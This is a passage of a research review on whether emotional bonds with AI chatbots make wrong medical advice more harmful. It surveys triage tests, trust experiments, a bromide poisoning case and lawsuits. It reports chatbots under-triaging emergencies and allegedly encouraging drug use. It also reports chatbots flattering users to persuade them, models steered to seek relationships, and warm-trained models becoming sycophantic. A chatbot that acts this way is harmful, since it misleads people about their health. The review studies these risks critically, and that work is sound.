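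The university describes three problems in the conversations. Participants often didn't know which details the chatbot needed. Small differences in wording produced very different answers, for example when a user mentioned a trip to Saudi Arabia or wrote that a headache had come on "suddenly". The chatbots also often mixed good and bad recommendations, which participants struggled to tell apart. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a physician's commentary on the trial, adds that some users misinterpreted what the chatbot told them. Some correct advice therefore reached participants without affecting their decisions.

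A participant who received good advice from the chatbot but chose something else relied on it too little. If feeling a bond with an AI makes people more willing to follow its advice, such a bond could have helped some participants in the trial and harmed others. The trial's main percentages don show how many would fall into each group, because a wrong decision could result from bad advice, from good advice that the participant ignored, or from a poor description of the symptoms. Participants got 34% of cases right after using the chatbots, but the AAFP summary gives that figure as the share that the chatbots diagnosed correctly, which blurs the distinction between the chatbots' errors and the participants' errors.

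Bean and colleagues also found that testing chatbots with multiple-choice medical questions or simulated patients would not have predicted these failures. A possible remedy is to have the AI ask more of the questions, so that users don't have to guess which details matter. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes an agent that interviews people about their symptoms. The paper compares the agent's list of likely diagnoses with those the same people reported receiving from a health professional.

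### How often newer chatbots get the urgency wrong

All three models in the Oxford trial came out in 2024, and their makers had released much stronger ones by the time the results appeared in February 2026. Most tests of newer models leave out human users. Researchers give the model a written case and ask it how urgently the patient needs care. Doctors call this decision triage, and under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs.

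The most widely reported test was of ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave it 60 written cases in 16 versions each, varying details such as the patient's race or whether relatives had played down the symptoms. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department immediately. It also recommended a doctor's visit in 64.8% of responses to cases that patients could have managed at home.

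The 51.6% failure rate is uncertain because the 64 responses came from only four written cases, which covered severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in all 128 responses. According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, OpenAI objected that people normally use the service in a conversation with follow-up questions, while the test required a single verdict from a single message.

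In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the standard version of the same 60 cases to six other recent models and varied how the models had to answer. With the original instructions, which required one of four letters, the models under-triaged the four emergency cases in 17% of responses. The figure was 50% when a patient-style message replaced the formal case and the models could answer in ordinary prose, and 21% when they got the same message but had to choose a letter. All the failures in prose were recommendations for same-day care, which the scoring counted as "within 24–48 hours". Same-day care may still be too slow for a severe asthma attack, but it is much less alarming than a two-day wait.

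In a separate experiment by the same team, the answer format had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for an asthma patient in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. So the percentages from these tests depend on the questions and the scoring as well as the chatbot. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found that 60% of the prose answers to the emergency cases made more urgent care conditional on something the patient had to check or report. Such an answer can be good advice, but a worried reader has to judge whether the condition is met.

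In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing and lung problems (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). Fifty of the questions described patients who needed emergency care at once. Respiratory physicians, who didn't know which chatbot had written each answer, judged 88.0% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers clinically acceptable, compared with 81.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 74.0% of Grok 4.1's. They found major safety errors in 3.3%, 6.0% and 10.0% of the answers, respectively.

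Two other studies found that chatbots mostly erred by being too cautious. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) ran 45 real cases from an online community through 22 OpenAI models, ten times each. The best model was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. When GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering, it recommended more care than the patient needed in 216 of its 217 errors. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a small British test, compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the symptom checker of NHS 111, the UK's public health helpline. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies, while the symptom checker missed one.

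| Systems tested | Emergency cases | Share of responses that were not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 4, in 16 versions each | 52% |
| Six other recent models | The same 4, standard version | 17% to 50%, depending on format |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 50 | 22% |
| 22 OpenAI models | 2 | 0%, except GPT-5 at 10% to 15% |
| ChatGPT and Gemini (British test) | 5 | 0% |

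The rows with two, four or five cases are weak evidence about emergencies in general. The 50 lung questions are better evidence, although Xiao and colleagues deliberately included far more emergencies than patients normally ask about. Other kinds of question may produce more errors. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test in which a fifth of the answers from five chatbots were "highly problematic".

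Asking a chatbot the same question twice is a weak check, because it may repeat the same mistake. Xiao and colleagues resubmitted every question in a new conversation several days later, and the clinical content of the two answers was inconsistent for 6% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5 and about 15% with Grok 4.1. A confident tone is also weak evidence that an answer is right. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 responses in which a chatbot rated a psychiatric emergency as less urgent than it was, and the chatbot stated high confidence in all of them.

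People who use a chatbot for comfort are probably more likely than others to tell it about suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health can respond to such messages with a banner showing a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the banner appeared in all 16 responses to a 27-year-old who had thought about an overdose, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results. In further tests, ten of 14 written cases of suicidal thoughts never triggered the banner. Someone who had seen it before could reasonably but wrongly take its absence to mean that their situation was less serious.

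### Whether people can tell a good answer from a bad one

A wrong answer does harm only if someone accepts it. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested whether people without medical training accept accurate answers more readily than inaccurate ones. They collected 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, a much older OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

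In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions, each with an answer, without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written it. They judged whether each answer was valid and rated its other qualities from 1 to 5.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
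| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |

The differences in the last two rows were small enough to be due to chance. In the earlier arithmetic, user B was close to the AI and acted on 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. These participants were similar, calling 95% of right answers and 87% of wrong ones valid, but they had no relationship with the source and didn't know what it was. People evidently don't need to feel close to an adviser to miss its medical mistakes, because many can't judge the content.

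But some of the "low accuracy" answers weren't clearly wrong, because an answer received that label even if three of the four physicians rated its accuracy "maybe" and the fourth "yes". The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy. The 87% therefore probably overstates how often people believe a medical answer that is definitely wrong.

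People can be more careful with advice when they know it comes from an AI. In another experiment by the same team, 100 participants read answers labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI assistance. The labels changed little overall, but participants trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they were labelled as a doctor's. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, also reports experiments in which people were less inclined to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. It notes that this evidence is largely about what people say they would do, which can differ a lot from what they do, as it did for the students Jones and colleagues tested.

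A rough calculation shows how much difference an emotional bond with a chatbot could make. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency of 8% of the emergencies in the lung study. If users believe 87% of such answers regardless of how they feel about the chatbot, about 7 in every 100 people with an emergency would receive one and believe it. A bond that removed all remaining doubt would raise this to 8, while switching to Grok 4.1 would raise it to about 19 even without a bond. But if users without a bond accept only 45% of wrong answers, as user A did, the figure starts below 4 in 100 and a strong bond could more than double it. The size of the effect depends on how sceptical people are of advice about their own symptoms, but Shekar's participants were reading about somebody else's.

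### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a case report by the patient's own doctors, describes the best-documented injury. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an American emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, while the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He recovered over a three-week stay.

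As he improved, he explained that he had read about the harmful effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to eliminate chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Bromide was once common in sedatives, but American regulators removed it from medicines because it is toxic.

The poisoning is well established, but ChatGPT's exact role isn't, because the doctors never saw the conversation. They report that the man read in ChatGPT's answer that bromide could replace chloride, but they think the answer was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and mentioned that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. The original answer may therefore have been correct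 for cleaning but disastrous when applied to food. In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question to four current chatbots, and none repeated the mistake (*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, 2026).

Nothing in the report suggests that the man felt attached to ChatGPT. He had studied nutrition at college and treated the diet as a personal experiment, so confidence in his own knowledge may have mattered more than any kind of trust. The case still illustrates the third factor in the harm calculation, the damage done before correction. He took bromide for three months, and at first told hospital staff that he took no medicines or supplements. A pharmacist or relative who knew about the experiment might have stopped it in the first week.

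### What families allege in court

Lawsuits describe longer relationships with chatbots, but complaints give only one side's account, and no court has ruled on the ones below. The case closest to the hypothesis concerns Sam Nelson, a Californian university student who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, aged 19. His parents sued OpenAI a year later, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax, a prescription sedative, for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. The complaint attributes his death to the combination of these drugs with alcohol, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026).

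Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that Nelson, a student, started using ChatGPT in 2023 for homework and computer problems, then asked about drugs, and that ChatGPT at first refused to answer. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, the family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT later encouraged increasingly dangerous behaviour for several months.

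If the complaint is accurate, Nelson had used ChatGPT for a long time before trusting a wrong answer, with fatal results. But the trust it describes is mostly trust in ChatGPT's competence. When Nelson's mother asked whether ChatGPT was always reliable, Nelson replied that it had access to "everything on the Internet" and so "had to be right", according to Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026). A person can come to believe this after two years of good homework answers without ever feeling cared for. Those answers were some evidence that ChatGPT was reliable on homework, but Nelson may have relied on them for a subject where they didn't apply.

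In another complaint, from October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for Wan to stop taking the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that Wan went from 400 mg a day to none, according to the complaint, and that no court has tested whether this contributed to Wan's death. At each of the many steps in the alleged schedule, ChatGPT could have sent Wan to a doctor, or Wan could have asked one.

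A Florida man's lawsuit is the only one of these cases in which the alleged advice was itself comforting. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports his allegation. According to Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice* (2026), he had an embolism, a blockage in a blood vessel, and ChatGPT told him that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail" when he needed urgent help. A sentence like that could persuade someone to stay at home because it is soothing, appeals to their faith, or comes from a source they have learned to trust. We can't tell from the quotation which of these mattered, if any.

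These cases can't establish how often such harm occurs. More than 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT for health questions in January 2026, according to OpenAI figures cited by Medical Economics. Lawyers hear about the deaths and near-deaths, but rarely about a user who confided in a chatbot for a year and went to hospital in time because it told them to. The chat logs could still be useful if they become public in court, because they would show how long each person had used the chatbot, what they talked about besides medicine, and whether they questioned the advice before following it.

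### Strangers with invented symptoms

None of these studies compared people who feel close to a chatbot with people who don't. Most of the urgency tests involved no human users. Shekar and colleagues asked participants about trust but not about closeness, and in their main experiment participants didn't know who had written the answers. The Oxford trial varied whether people had a chatbot to consult, not how close they felt to it. The evidence so far therefore doesn't show whether emotional reliance makes wrong medical answers more harmful.

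The evidence also comes from people in a different situation from someone who has confided in a chatbot for months. A participant with an invented headache loses nothing by choosing badly. A real patient has more reason to check the advice and can notice the pain getting worse, but is also frightened, and in Gino and colleagues' experiments anxious people were worse at telling good advice from bad. Months of conversation could also improve or worsen the outcome. Participants in the Oxford trial often left out important details, whereas a regular user may already have told the chatbot that they take warfarin. Xiao and colleagues switched off memory and personalisation where they could, so their results exclude any such benefit.

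A chatbot's advice can also change when users mention what other people think of their symptoms. In the ChatGPT Health test, some messages said that family or friends had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, the recommended urgency shifted in 13.3% of responses to these messages, compared with 3.3% without the reassurance. Nearly all the shifted recommendations were still medically acceptable. But a person who writes to a chatbot every evening passes on many such remarks, and a chatbot with a memory could draw on them long after the user has forgotten them.

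Short studies can't measure a delay in correction either, because the session ends before anyone could get worse. Following real patients would help. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed 25 people with current health problems, from broken bones to cancer, through four weeks of using chatbots around their medical visits. A group that small can show how patients use a chatbot, but not whether feeling close to it changes what they accept. A study would need about 390 people in each of two groups, with each person judging one answer, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the acceptance of wrong answers from 45% to 55%.

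Testing whether people are more likely to follow wrong medical advice when an AI feels warm or close would require giving them wrong answers. No ethics committee would let researchers secretly give sick people dangerous advice, so these experiments have to use questions where a mistake does participants little harm.

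## Do people accept more wrong answers from an AI that feels warm or close?

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used trivia questions to test whether people accept more of a chatbot's mistakes when it writes in a warm, friendly way, and found some evidence that they do. Trivia questions have known answers, and participants lose almost nothing by getting one wrong. A larger experiment by the same team found no such effect on people's decisions. Acceptance differed most in experiments that varied how often the chatbot had been right before.

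### The same answers in a warmer voice

Each of the 199 participants in the trivia experiment answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question was shown with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions, chosen at random, and wrong for the other three. Participants could ask the chatbot more, search the web or consult other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the sites they opened.

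Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm chatbot rewrote the neutral answers, keeping the content but opening with "Amazing question!", adding emojis and ending with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. The error rate was therefore 50% in both groups, and only the tone differed.

People who used the warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often. Warmth roughly doubled the estimated odds of agreeing (0.72 on the log-odds scale, p = .030), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.9 times the odds, so the true effect could be trivial or very large. The researchers also estimated about a dozen effects in each of several models, and with that many tests a few results are likely to look significant by chance.

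Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers. But the estimate for right answers was 0.66 (p = .057), which is almost the same size and only just misses the usual threshold. A simpler reading is that warmth made people a little readier to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. For an average participant on an average question, the estimates correspond to these percentages:

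| | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a right answer | 75% | 85% |
| Agrees with a wrong answer | 35% | 53% |

These figures come from the models' coefficients and aren't raw counts. Agreement with wrong answers rises by more points because it starts lower and has more room to rise.

In the example of users A and B, acting on a right answer gained 1 point and acting on a wrong one lost 9. With those values, if the AI were wrong 5% of the time, the warm group would score 573 points over 1,000 answers and the neutral group 555, because the warm group would reject less good advice. The warm group would score lower than the neutral group once the error rate passed about 6%, though the estimates are too imprecise to establish that threshold. A doubling of the odds of accepting an error is therefore not enough to show that warmth does harm overall.

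Warmth also had no significant effect on how many questions people got right, even when the chatbot was wrong (p = .347). Each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Some people in the warm group may have swapped one wrong answer for another. This wouldn't change their quiz scores, but it could matter in medicine, where some wrong answers are much more dangerous than others.

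The chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to whether participants opened other sites, although the hypothesis suggests that people who feel cared for stop checking. Checking looked more like a personal habit, since 82 people visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 did so for none. Yazan and colleagues suspect that people who found websites contradicting the chatbot were more likely to side with it if it was friendly, but the experiment didn't test this directly.

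General trust in chatbots was more clearly linked to people's behavior than warmth was. People who trusted chatbots more visited fewer other sites and agreed more with wrong answers. One wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it." Such trust could easily come from finding a chatbot useful, without any affection for it. People also filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so some may have reported high trust because they had just agreed with a chatbot six times.

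Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot agreed with it much less, so they accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. People who felt familiar with the topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers had chosen wrong answers that often appear in search results, and people who knew a little about the topic may have seen them before.

The experiment may understate the effect of warmth, because participants found even the neutral chatbot somewhat warm. They rated its warmth at 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm one. When the researchers asked how they had decided what to trust, only seven people mentioned warmth, and four of them gave it as a reason to trust the chatbot less.

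### A friendly assistant that disagreed with experts

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested warmth again with 407 people. Participants read about an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve that budget. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated. It used the same arguments with everyone, but its tone was either neutral or warm, and for some people it explained the arguments through their own job, studies or hobbies.

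Of the people who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% in each group rejected it after the conversation. Neither warmth nor tailoring made a detectable difference to these decisions. Confidence in the experts fell most among people who had the neutral, untailored assistant. Warmth alone reduced that fall by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, as did tailoring alone. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as the neutral, untailored one.

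Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent or made people suspect that it was trying to win them over, but they did not test either explanation.

The result doesn't contradict the trivia experiment outright. The budget had no correct answer, so people who switched were deferring to the AI, but their switching can't be counted as accepting an error. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth matters mainly when people are uncertain, and that uncertainty counted for little here because a wrong decision had no personal consequences. That isn't very convincing, because the stakes were also low in the trivia experiment, where a wrong answer cost ten pence at most. The trivia result may also have been partly luck.

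The team also asked participants about their emotional trust, which is close to relational trust, and their competence-based trust. People with more competence-based trust were more likely to follow the AI (p = .040). Emotional trust had no significant link with whether people followed the AI, but it was associated with a smaller loss of confidence in the experts.

This appears to count against the hypothesis, since people with warmer feelings moved less. But the two kinds of trust correlated at about .77, almost exactly the figure in the meta-analysis Legood and colleagues cite. When two measures overlap this much, it is hard to separate their effects statistically, and small quirks in the data can push the estimates in opposite directions. Participants here also answered the questionnaire after making the decision.

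Participants who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow it. They resemble the computer science students who distrusted AI and used it constantly.

### Preferring an adviser that gives worse advice

Yazan and colleagues cite an earlier financial study as a sign that people can trust a friendly AI more even when it serves them badly. In that study, *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), 64 people discussed investments with AI advisers in a laboratory. Each participant played an investor with particular preferences, such as a cautious person who wanted regular dividends. They discussed several companies with the adviser and rated each as an investment. The researchers then compared the resulting ranking with a financial expert's.

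One part of the study compared an extroverted adviser with a conscientious one. Participants were more satisfied with the extroverted adviser and had more emotional trust in it, although it gave worse advice. The instructions that made this adviser outgoing and agreeable also made it low in conscientiousness, so its manner and the quality of its advice changed together. People would do worse with it even if they followed both advisers equally closely, so the experiment doesn't show whether they accepted errors more readily from the extroverted one. The study also had few participants, and none had their own money at stake.

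Higher trust in an AI doesn't always change what people do with real money. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. People rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, but average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

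This is weaker evidence against the importance of trust than it first appears. When advisers named an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, so people who followed either kind closely would have donated similar amounts. The AI also endorsed what people were already planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and people can like an adviser that mostly agrees with them without changing any decisions. An experiment can only show whether trust makes people follow bad advice if the advice differs from what they would have done anyway.

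What people believe about the AI may matter as well as how they feel. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, distinguish believing that an AI has experiences, such as emotions or consciousness, from believing that it is intelligent. Thinking that a chatbot cares about you is a belief of the first kind, and thinking that it can work out whether two drugs interact is a belief of the second. They note that earlier research offered some support for a link between humanlike qualities and trust, but left the effect of attributing consciousness unclear. Making a chatbot more humanlike in an experiment could strengthen both beliefs at once, which would make it hard to tell which one led people to accept its answers.

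### Days and weeks with the same AI

Few people form much of a bond with a chatbot in one sitting. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations with one group, had a summary of a long personal questionnaire for another, and had no personal information for a third.

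With each session, people in all three groups felt slightly closer to the chatbot, saw it as more competent, and said they were more willing to act on its advice. Perceived competence and closeness rose at almost the same rate (0.14 and 0.15 points per session). Either could have made people more willing to take advice, or they may have just been getting used to the task.

After the fifth session, the participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip. They believed they would earn ten cents for each plausible use, up to twenty, and another $2 if all twenty were plausible. An AI assistant offered twenty suggestions, ten of which the researchers had classed as impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. The personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the group without personalisation. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted, on average, about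 0.5 more of the plausible suggestions, but this result was exploratory and the researchers didn't correct it for multiple tests.

Comparing the experiment's groups can't show whether feeling close to an AI makes people accept its errors, because the experiment randomised personalisation, which didn't affect closeness. The average closeness scores were 4.16 without personalisation, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the questionnaire. Everyone also did the paperclip task only once, at the end, so there is no score from the first day for comparison.

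Akbulut and colleagues could check whether the participants who felt closest to the AI accepted more of the impossible suggestions. This would help, but those people might also be more trusting or less attentive in general. The task also differs greatly from confiding in an AI, since the suggestions came from a prepared list and had nothing to do with the week's conversations. Some of the "impossible" uses are debatable too. A participant who believed that a paperclip could pick a deadbolt lock may have got the idea from films rather than the AI.

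Another result that may matter more for harm is that, by the end of the study, people were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Akbulut and colleagues also report that comfort with asking humans fell in two of the groups, but not in the one whose chatbot had the questionnaire. If people consult others less, a wrong answer can go uncorrected for longer, even if they are no more likely to believe it.

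Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came much closer to randomly assigning people to bond with an AI. In their main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the AI tried to build a relationship, for example by joking, expressing simulated emotion, disclosing things about "itself" and showing interest in the user's life.

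They did this by altering the numbers inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and the team trained a vector, another list of numbers, that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour. Adding the vector while the model wrote made it friendlier, and subtracting it made it colder and more formal. The team controlled the strength of the effect by multiplying the vector by different amounts, with five settings from −1 to +1. Unlike a written instruction, the setting is hard for users to override by asking the AI to behave differently.

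On 100-point scales, people with a relationship-seeking AI felt 10.3 points more understood by it than people with a relationship-avoiding one, and 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended. They also scored 2.7 points higher on reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice and using information from it. Ratings of the AI's helpfulness differed by only 0.2 points. So the researchers had strengthened the bond while barely changing how useful people thought the AI was, which surveys of trust can't do.

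The rise in reliance was small, however, and the topic of conversation had a bigger effect. People assigned to discuss personal and emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed UK policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Part of this gap may come from the measure itself, because one of its components is wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and conversations about policy are less likely to involve personal problems.

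The trial also suggests that a friendly tone on the first day is a poor substitute for months of attachment. Relationship-seeking AI was 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding AI in the first session, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Over the month, people felt less understood by the AI but sadder about conversations ending, especially near the end of the final week. Attachment was strongest at moderate settings of the dial, and the friendliest AI put some people off. The median model that companies released in 2025 had a setting of about 0.28, which is on the relationship-seeking side.

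Kirk and colleagues didn't deliberately include wrong answers in the AI's advice. A person who reports acting on an AI's advice more often may be acting on good advice, so the 2.7 points could represent a benefit, a harm or some of each.

### Whether mistakes correct misplaced trust

Someone who trusts an AI too much could learn from its errors if they find out about them. Jones and colleagues studied this over successive conversations in which a chatbot disagreed with participants and tried to change their answers. When participants learned the right answer each time, a chatbot that was always wrong persuaded 56% of them in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. For a chatbot that was always right, the figure rose from 80% to 95%.

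A good record made people more likely to accept the chatbot's next mistake. Jones and colleagues used questions that people had already answered correctly and confidently. Among participants who received feedback, a chatbot that had been right four times persuaded 67% to abandon the right answer, compared with 21% for one that had been wrong four times. The researchers describe this as people learning to trust helpful models, which is true, but the 67% were also relying on the chatbot too much. Their trust was based on good evidence, and they didn't need to feel affection for the chatbot to accept its error.

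It was still reasonable for those people to trust the better chatbot, because someone who follows an adviser with a perfect record will usually be right and will be wrong only on the rare occasion when the adviser fails. Trust becomes a problem when it doesn't depend on the adviser's record. Without feedback, the always-wrong chatbot still persuaded 48% of people. On questions where participants had felt unsure, also without feedback, about 90% were persuaded whether the chatbot had been right every time, half the time or never.

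These conversations probably did build some rapport, and Jones and colleagues tested whether it mattered by giving some participants only a hint that named an answer, instead of a conversation. Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of people, compared with 17% for hints. But when participants got feedback, a good record also made hints more persuasive. Hints persuaded 25% of people after four right answers and 6% after four wrong ones. On the main measure, the benefit of a good record was not significantly larger for conversations than for hints. One would expect this if people had mostly learned how often the source was right, rather than grown fond of it.

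The chatbot's manner may also have contributed. Jones and colleagues analysed the conversations and found that flattery was the tactic most strongly correlated with success. They didn't assign flattery at random, so it may have worked best on people who were already inclined to agree, or a chatbot may have had more to praise when a conversation was going well.

Their last experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and people trusted the AI more from the start. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% of people and human advisers persuaded 50%. The AI also gained more from a good record. It persuaded 90% of people after four right answers and 55% after two right and two wrong, while human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%. Participants rated the AI as both more reliable and more likeable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competence.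 But if trust in an AI starts high, a growing bond has less room to raise it, and it matters more whether errors can lower it.

If McAllister's account applies to AI, a bond would interfere with this learning, but there is little direct evidence. Yazan and colleagues cite 2024 work by Cao and colleagues in which people were more forgiving of a chatbot's errors when it seemed more human. But a person can forgive a wrong answer and keep using the chatbot while checking what it tells them from then on. Forgiveness leads to overreliance only if they don't check those later answers.

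Some evidence points the other way. Participants in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues found the always-wrong chatbot less likeable as well as less reliable, so errors can weaken liking before a bond forms. In Aaker and colleagues' photography experiment, the sincere brand suffered lasting damage, which also suggests that closeness doesn't always protect an adviser. Users who feel close to an AI might excuse small errors but abandon it after a serious one, which would make the average effect on acceptance hard to predict.

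They may also get less feedback than other users. A person who asks an AI to fix a spreadsheet finds out within a minute whether the formula works. As Jones and colleagues point out, some questions about other people never get a decisive answer, and those are the ones people bring to a confidant. Someone could talk to an AI about their marriage for years and form a strong impression that it is wise, with almost no evidence of whether it is.

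### What each experiment varied

The experiments differ so much in what they changed and measured that counting positive and negative results would be misleading.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Planted errors? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues, trivia | Tone | Yes | More agreement with wrong answers, and a similar but non-significant rise for right ones |
| Yazan and colleagues, flood barrier | Tone and tailoring | No correct answer | No detectable effect on decisions |
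| Takayanagi and colleagues | Personality, which also changed the quality of advice | No | More emotional trust in the worse adviser |
| Maier and colleagues | AI, human or no adviser | No correct answer | More trust in the AI, no significant difference in donations |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Personalisation | Yes | No difference in errors accepted or in closeness |
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking behaviour | No | More attachment, slightly more self-reported reliance |
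| Jones and colleagues | Track record and feedback | Yes | With feedback, 67% accepted an error after a good record and 21% after a bad one |

None of these studies randomly assigned people to become emotionally reliant on an AI and then gave them wrong answers. The trivia experiment included wrong answers, but participants had no bond with the AI beyond its friendly tone. The four-week trial did involve a bond, but it didn't include wrong answers.

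In a combined experiment, researchers could repeat the four-week trial and then give everyone the same mix of right and wrong answers in the same neutral wording, so that tone couldn't explain any difference. Telling half of the participants which answers were right would also show whether a bond makes people slower to learn from mistakes.

The main difficulty is that the effect may be small. About 390 people per group would be enough to detect a 10-point rise in the acceptance of wrong answers, but the relationship-seeking AI raised self-reported reliance by only 2.7 points. If acceptance of wrong answers rose by the same amount, detecting it would take about 5,300 people per group with each person judging one answer, or fewer people with each judging several. Any of the experiments above could easily miss an effect that small, but among hundreds of millions of users it could still lead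 many more people to act on wrong answers.

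## Do emotionally reliant users also receive more errors or face higher stakes?

The comparison of users A and B assumed that the AI was wrong equally often for both, and that each mistake harmed them equally. Either assumption could be wrong. People who turn to an AI for comfort may prefer friendlier systems, mention their sadness when they ask about a medicine, and ask more questions about their relationships. There is some evidence that all three lead to worse answers. These users may also be ill, in debt or alone more often than others, so the same mistake may harm them more. Reliant users could then suffer more harm even if their bond with the AI never changed what they believed.

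### Five models retrained to be warm

The main evidence on friendlier systems comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), published in *Nature* in April. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then took five language models, ranging from a small version of Meta's Llama to OpenAI's GPT-4o, trained each further on the rewritten replies, and compared it with its original version.

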